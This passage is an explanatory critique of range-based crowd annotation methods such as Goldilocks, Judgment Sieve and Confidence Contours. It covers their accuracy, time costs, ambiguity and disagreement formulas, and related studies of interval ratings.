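They then measured how far each method was from the reference using the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to make two distributions match, multiplied by how far they would have to move. Suppose three of five people say that A is higher than B and two can't tell them apart. If the ranges give four "higher" and one "indistinguishable", one fifth of the answers must move one step, so the distance is 0.2. Direct scores that all put A higher have a distance of 0.4, and overlapping confidence intervals have a distance of 0.6. The average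 distances in the study were:

| Method | Toxicity | Satiety |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Direct scores | 0.367 | 0.449 |
| Confidence intervals | 0.451 | 0.597 |

Ranges came closest in both tasks, but they were only 9% closer than direct scores for toxicity and 6% closer for satiety. The paper reports no significance test for these differences.

Small samples also make the distances hard to interpret. With five annotators, each share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. If a population were evenly split between "higher" and "indistinguishable" for some pair, two random groups of five people from it would have an average distance of about 0.25, even if both used the same method. The paper doesn't report how many people compared each pair, but if the number was similar, much of the 0.332 could be sampling error. That error affects all the methods, so it doesn't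 explain why ranges did better, but it makes a gap of 0.035 less convincing.

The conditions in the comparison with direct scores also differed in several ways. Workers who marked ranges saw example items and their own earlier answers, while workers who gave single scores saw only text labels. Since examples alone had made toxicity scores more consistent in Study 1, they could account for some or all of the improvement. Replacing each range with its midpoint and comparing the midpoints would help show how much the width of the ranges contributes.

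Direct scores were also at a disadvantage because two positions on a continuous slider almost never match exactly. They could therefore hardly ever produce "indistinguishable", which the people making the reference comparisons could choose. A project could instead treat scores closer than some small gap as a tie, with no extra work for annotators. Ranges would need to work better than that method to justify the extra work they require.

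The much larger advantage over confidence intervals is weak evidence for ranges. A confidence interval describes how precisely the researchers know the crowd's mean score, and it shrinks as more people give scores, however ambiguous the item is. Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is also a strict test, roughly equivalent to a significance level of 0.6% when the intervals are equally wide. And because comparing intervals gives only one answer per pair, it can't match a reference in which people are divided.

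### Overlap is a cautious test

When people had told two items apart in direct comparisons, ranges wrongly marked the pair as indistinguishable 22.1% of the time in the toxicity task and 30.9% in the satiety task. Confidence intervals did so 43.5% and 68.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that ranges better measure how finely people can distinguish items. But the paper doesn't report the opposite error, which is how often each method separated items that people couldn't tell apart. A method that marked every pair as distinguishable would have an error rate of zero on this measure.

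Overlapping ranges can hide a difference that the annotator sees clearly. For example, an annotator might see two copies of a rude comment, one with an extra mild insult. Without the context, they might give both a range of 3 to 6, yet be certain that the copy with the extra insult is worse. The missing context affects both comments in the same way, so it creates doubt about their positions but not about their order. Goldilocks can avoid this problem if one comment is already on the scale as a reference when the annotator places the other. It can't for comments that different annotators placed, or that the same annotator never compared.

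The rule also ignores how much two ranges overlap. Ana's ranges for the joke and the threat overlap only from 6.0 to 6.5. If every position within a range were equally likely and the two positions were independent, the threat would have an 87.5% chance of being higher. The overlap rule treats the two as indistinguishable, just as it would if their ranges were identical. Treating ranges as probabilities in this way would keep more information, but annotators don't say that every position in a range is equally likely.

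Under the rule, A can overlap B and B can overlap C while A lies entirely below C. This apparent flaw matches how people often perceive differences, since two that are each too slight to notice can add up to one that is obvious.

### Width and disagreement

In Study 3, the width of an item's ranges had almost no relationship to how much people disagreed about the item, which a project could measure with single scores. In both tasks, the average range width explained less than 1% of the variation in the confidence intervals from single scores.

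The results for the food photographs suggest why the width of workers' ranges might not match how much the workers disagree. Workers disagreed more about the least filling foods, but didn't give them wider ranges. Chen and colleagues think that each worker was confident about which foods don't fill them up, and that these opinions differed.

This explanation is plausible, but a near-zero correlation doesn't show that widths measure ambiguity, because random widths would give the same result. Averages over five people are also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. It would be better evidence if width predicted something else that should depend on doubt, such as whether annotators change their answer when they see the item again.

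### What ranges cost

The table shows the median time for one worker to complete a group of ten items, including training:

| Task | Toxicity | Satiety |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single scores | 238 seconds | 307.5 seconds |
| Ten ranges | 592.5 seconds | 429.5 seconds |
| All 45 comparisons | 502 seconds | 513.5 seconds |

Chen and colleagues compare the time it takes to collect ranges with the total time for single scores and all the comparisons, because ranges provide both kinds of information. Ranges take 20% less time for toxicity and 48% less for satiety.

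Ranges save time only when a project needs both scores and comparisons. For toxicity, a range took about 2.5 times as long as a single score, so five ranges per comment took about as long as twelve scores. Twelve scores would give a more precise average and a better estimate of disagreement, though they wouldn't show how unsure each person was. If a project needed only comparisons within a group of ten comments, collecting all 45 directly would have taken less time than collecting ten ranges.

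Ranges become more attractive as the group grows. At the same speeds, 20 toxicity ranges would take about 20 minutes, while all 190 possible comparisons would take about 35, though projects rarely need them all.

### Using ranges to decide what to fix

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang use Goldilocks ranges to choose a remedy for each item. Ambiguous items get more context. When people disagree about an item, a small group of workers discusses it and writes a guideline to prevent similar disagreements.

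On a scale from 0 to 1, let *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ be the ends of annotator *i*'s range, and let *N* be the number of annotators. An item's ambiguity is the average width of its ranges:

*M*ₐ = (1/*N*) Σ (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

Disagreement depends on overlap. Let *o*ᵢⱼ be the share of annotator *i*'s range that annotator *j*'s range covers. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the formula subtracts the width of *j*'s range, which is roughly the overlap to expect if *j* had placed it at random:

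agreement of *i* = Σ (*o*ᵢⱼ − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)), summed over all other annotators *j*

The item's disagreement score, *M*d, is the average of these values with the sign reversed. Zero means that ranges overlap about as much as random ones would, and a negative score means they overlap more. Converting Ana's and Cleo's ranges to this scale gives:

| Comment | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Nice work, genius" | 0.50 | −0.33 |
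| The joke | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The threat | 0.125 | −0.625 |

These scores identify "Nice work, genius" as the ambiguous comment and the joke as the disputed one. But when two people's ranges don't overlap, the disagreement score depends only on how wide the ranges are. Two people who mark 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1 get a disagreement score of 0.1, although they are certain of nearly opposite answers. Two people who are less sure, and mark 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, get a higher score of 0.4. Using the distance between the midpoints of the ranges would avoid this problem. On the original seven-point scale, that distance is 4.75 points for the joke and 0.5 for "Nice work, genius".

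### Context and guidelines in practice

Chen and Zhang tested the remedies on 50 Wikipedia comments, which workers rated for toxicity, and 50 word pairs, which they rated for similarity. Five workers marked ranges for each item in each of three conditions. One group saw no additional information. Another saw context, which was the comment being replied to in the toxicity task and a sentence containing each word in the similarity task. The last group saw guidelines that other workers had written after discussing items. Nobody in this group had taken part in a discussion, so the experiment did not test discussion itself.

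Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for toxicity and 21.4% for word similarity. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for toxicity and 22.2% for word similarity. All four reductions were statistically significant.

They are probably too large, because the top tenth is only five items, and the researchers chose them by the same scores they later used as the starting point. As with the least consistent sessions in Study 2, some improvement was likely to occur by chance. The researchers could have measured this effect by having new workers rate the items again without any added information.

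Some evidence suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones. Chance alone should have produced similar falls with either remedy. But with so few items, a significant result for one remedy and not the other is weak evidence that they work differently.

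Guidelines made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous, perhaps because they drew attention to kinds of similarity that workers hadn't considered. Across all items, context reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 3.5% for toxicity and 2.1% for word similarity. Neither increase was significant at the researchers' chosen level. Guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement across all items. Many guidelines covered only a few cases, such as one that classed criticism of policies rather than people as non-toxic.

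More context can reveal ambiguity as well as remove it. The words "bank" and "money" became harder to rate when the example sentence for "bank" was "He sat on the bank of the river". The wider ranges are arguably an improvement, because the earlier workers had probably not thought of the river meaning.

Finally, the researchers simulated a project that gives context to the most ambiguous tenth of items, guidelines to the most disputed tenth and nothing to the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not by a statistically significant amount. Most items kept their original ranges, which limited how far the averages could fall. The simulation also replaced only the highest scores, so chance alone would tend to lower the averages. The results therefore don't show that choosing a remedy for each item works better than giving context for every item.

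### Do wider ranges mean more doubt?

Survey researchers have more directly tested a simpler kind of range, drawn on a scale without reference items. In *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020), 40 people answered questions by drawing an ellipse along a scale, making it wider when their answer was less certain or more variable. The researchers controlled how much people could know, so they could check whether the widths changed as they should.

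In one task, people saw rows of seven blue and yellow marbles and estimated how many in each row were blue. The researchers hid six marbles in each row, then three, then none. The fitted ellipses widened when more marbles were hidden, but only about 78% as much as the range of possible answers did. With six hidden, the number of blue marbles could vary across 86% of the scale, while the ellipses covered about 67%. When people could see that rows contained different numbers of blue marbles, they reported that variation almost exactly.

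Ellerby and colleagues interpret the narrow ellipses as overconfidence, which many earlier studies of interval estimates had found. But leaving out very unlikely answers can be reasonable. If each of the six hidden marbles is equally likely to be blue or yellow, there is a 97% chance that between one and five of them are blue, yet that range covers only 57% of the scale. Whether people were overconfident depends on whether they meant their ellipses to include every possible answer or only the plausible ones. Goldilocks gives annotators a clearer rule for where to end a range.

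The marble task also shows that a range can mean two things. It can cover the possible values of a single unknown number, or it can describe something that varies. An annotator who has no doubts about a long comment might still give it a wide range because it starts politely and ends with an insult. Instructions need to specify which meaning applies.

Ellipses were also wider when questions were unclear. When people rated how well a word described their personality, ellipses were widest for invented words, narrower for rare ones such as "taciturn" and narrowest for common ones such as "quiet". But when asked what a recycling rate of 10% would become if it increased by 50%, most people seem to have chosen one reading without noticing the other. Some apparently added half the original rate and others added 50 percentage points, so the ambiguous wording mainly produced disagreement. Ellipses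 were about three times as wide on average as for a question about doubling the rate, but the difference wasn't significant.

The same could happen with toxicity. If Ana takes "Nice work, genius" as a joke and Ben takes it as an insult, and neither thinks of the other reading, both will mark narrow ranges, because ranges record only the ambiguity that annotators notice. The formulas in *Judgment Sieve* would then indicate that a guideline is needed, when showing Ana and Ben the missing conversation would resolve the disagreement.

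Ellerby and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more overconfident when they give a whole interval at once than when they build it in several steps. That evidence supports the two-step design of Goldilocks, although Study 3 didn't compare it with a version that asks for both ends together.

### Personal habits and the ends of the scale

People may differ in how wide they make ranges, just as they differ in how they use scores. The University of Marburg's *New publication in Behavior Research Methods* (2024) summarises a study in which people described their personality with ranges. The widths were stable over time, with a reliability of at least 0.73. But widths for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at 0.94 or more, which suggests that width mainly reflected a personal habit of marking wide or narrow ranges.

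Habit may matter less in other tasks. *The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) describes a later study in which the same people gave ranges in several tasks, such as forecasting votes and estimating health risks. Except for the two personality scales, range widths tended to correlate more strongly within a task than between tasks. People therefore seem to adjust their ranges to the task, but they may still have personal habits within a task such as rating toxicity.

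If some annotators habitually mark wide ranges, an item's apparent ambiguity depends on who annotates it. This is a concern for *Judgment Sieve*, where each condition had 25 workers per task and different people worked in each condition. A few workers who mark wide ranges could raise the average width in one condition. Comparing each range with the same annotator's usual width would help if the annotator has marked enough items.

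Kloft and colleagues developed a statistical model that makes this correction while combining ranges from many people. It estimates how far each person shifts their ranges up or down the scale and how much they widen or narrow them. It also gives more weight to people whose answers fit the group's pattern. In the conditions they simulated, the model recovered the underlying ranges better than simple means or medians, as expected, because the simulated data came from the model itself. The weighting assumes that everyone shares one underlying answer, which is questionable for toxicity. This weighting could reduce the influence of the few annotators who know a dialect.

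The model also adjusts for the ends of the scale, where ranges have less room. To do this, it compares the width of a range, *w*, with the space below it, *a*, and the space above it, *b*, all as shares of the scale:

adjusted width = √(2/3) × ln(*w* / √(*ab*))

A range from 0.4 to 0.5 gets about −1.2, and an equally wide one from 0.8 to 0.9 gets −0.85, so the model treats the range nearer the end of the scale as more uncertain. Kloft and colleagues describe the adjustment as a pragmatic choice and don't claim it matches how people think. Some such adjustment still seems necessary. In Study 3, ranges for toxicity were narrower near both ends of the scale. Annotators may have been surer about extreme comments, or the scale may have cut their ranges off.

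### Later uses and models trained on ranges

Few later projects appear to use Goldilocks-style ranges, and the two best-documented ones come from the same research group. One is *Judgment Sieve*, which appears with Goldilocks in Chen's dissertation, *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (2023). The other, *Confidence Contours* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2023), applies the idea to images. Annotators drew two outlines around each object, an inner one for what definitely belongs to it and an outer one for what possibly does. Thirty biology students outlined growths in lung scans, and 15 other students outlined artificial blurred shapes.

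Drawing both outlines took 44 seconds per lung scan, compared with 27 for a single outline, so one annotator could record doubt in less time than two annotators needed to draw an outline each. Unlike the widths in Study 3, the area between the outlines correlated with disagreement among single outlines, at 0.59 for lung scans and 0.43 for the artificial shapes. Size could explain part of this correlation, because a large growth leaves more room for both doubt and disagreement. The images also contained parts that people might include or leave out, which could both make one annotator unsure and divide a group.

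The researchers also found that two outlines enclosed the range of other people's single outlines better than one outline did. This was almost inevitable because their measure penalises an annotator for including areas that others leave out or excluding areas that others include, but not for leaving an area undecided. Someone who marked the entire image as uncertain would therefore get a perfect score.

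Ye and colleagues trained 144 versions of standard image models on single outlines and on pairs of outlines. The models trained on pairs minimised the sum of the errors for the inner and outer outlines. Their final errors did not differ significantly from those of models trained on single outlines, so predicting two outlines was no harder than predicting one. Five medical experts who saw the predictions generally preferred two outlines to a continuous map of uncertainty, because a map doesn't show where to draw the line. For clear images, they were content with a single outline.

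A toxicity classifier could learn from ranges in the same way, by predicting a lower and an upper bound for each comment. A test of this classifier should check, on new comments, whether the predicted ranges are wide where individual annotators are unsure. It should also compare it with a classifier trained on single scores collected for the same money, which would buy about 2.5 single scores for each toxicity range.
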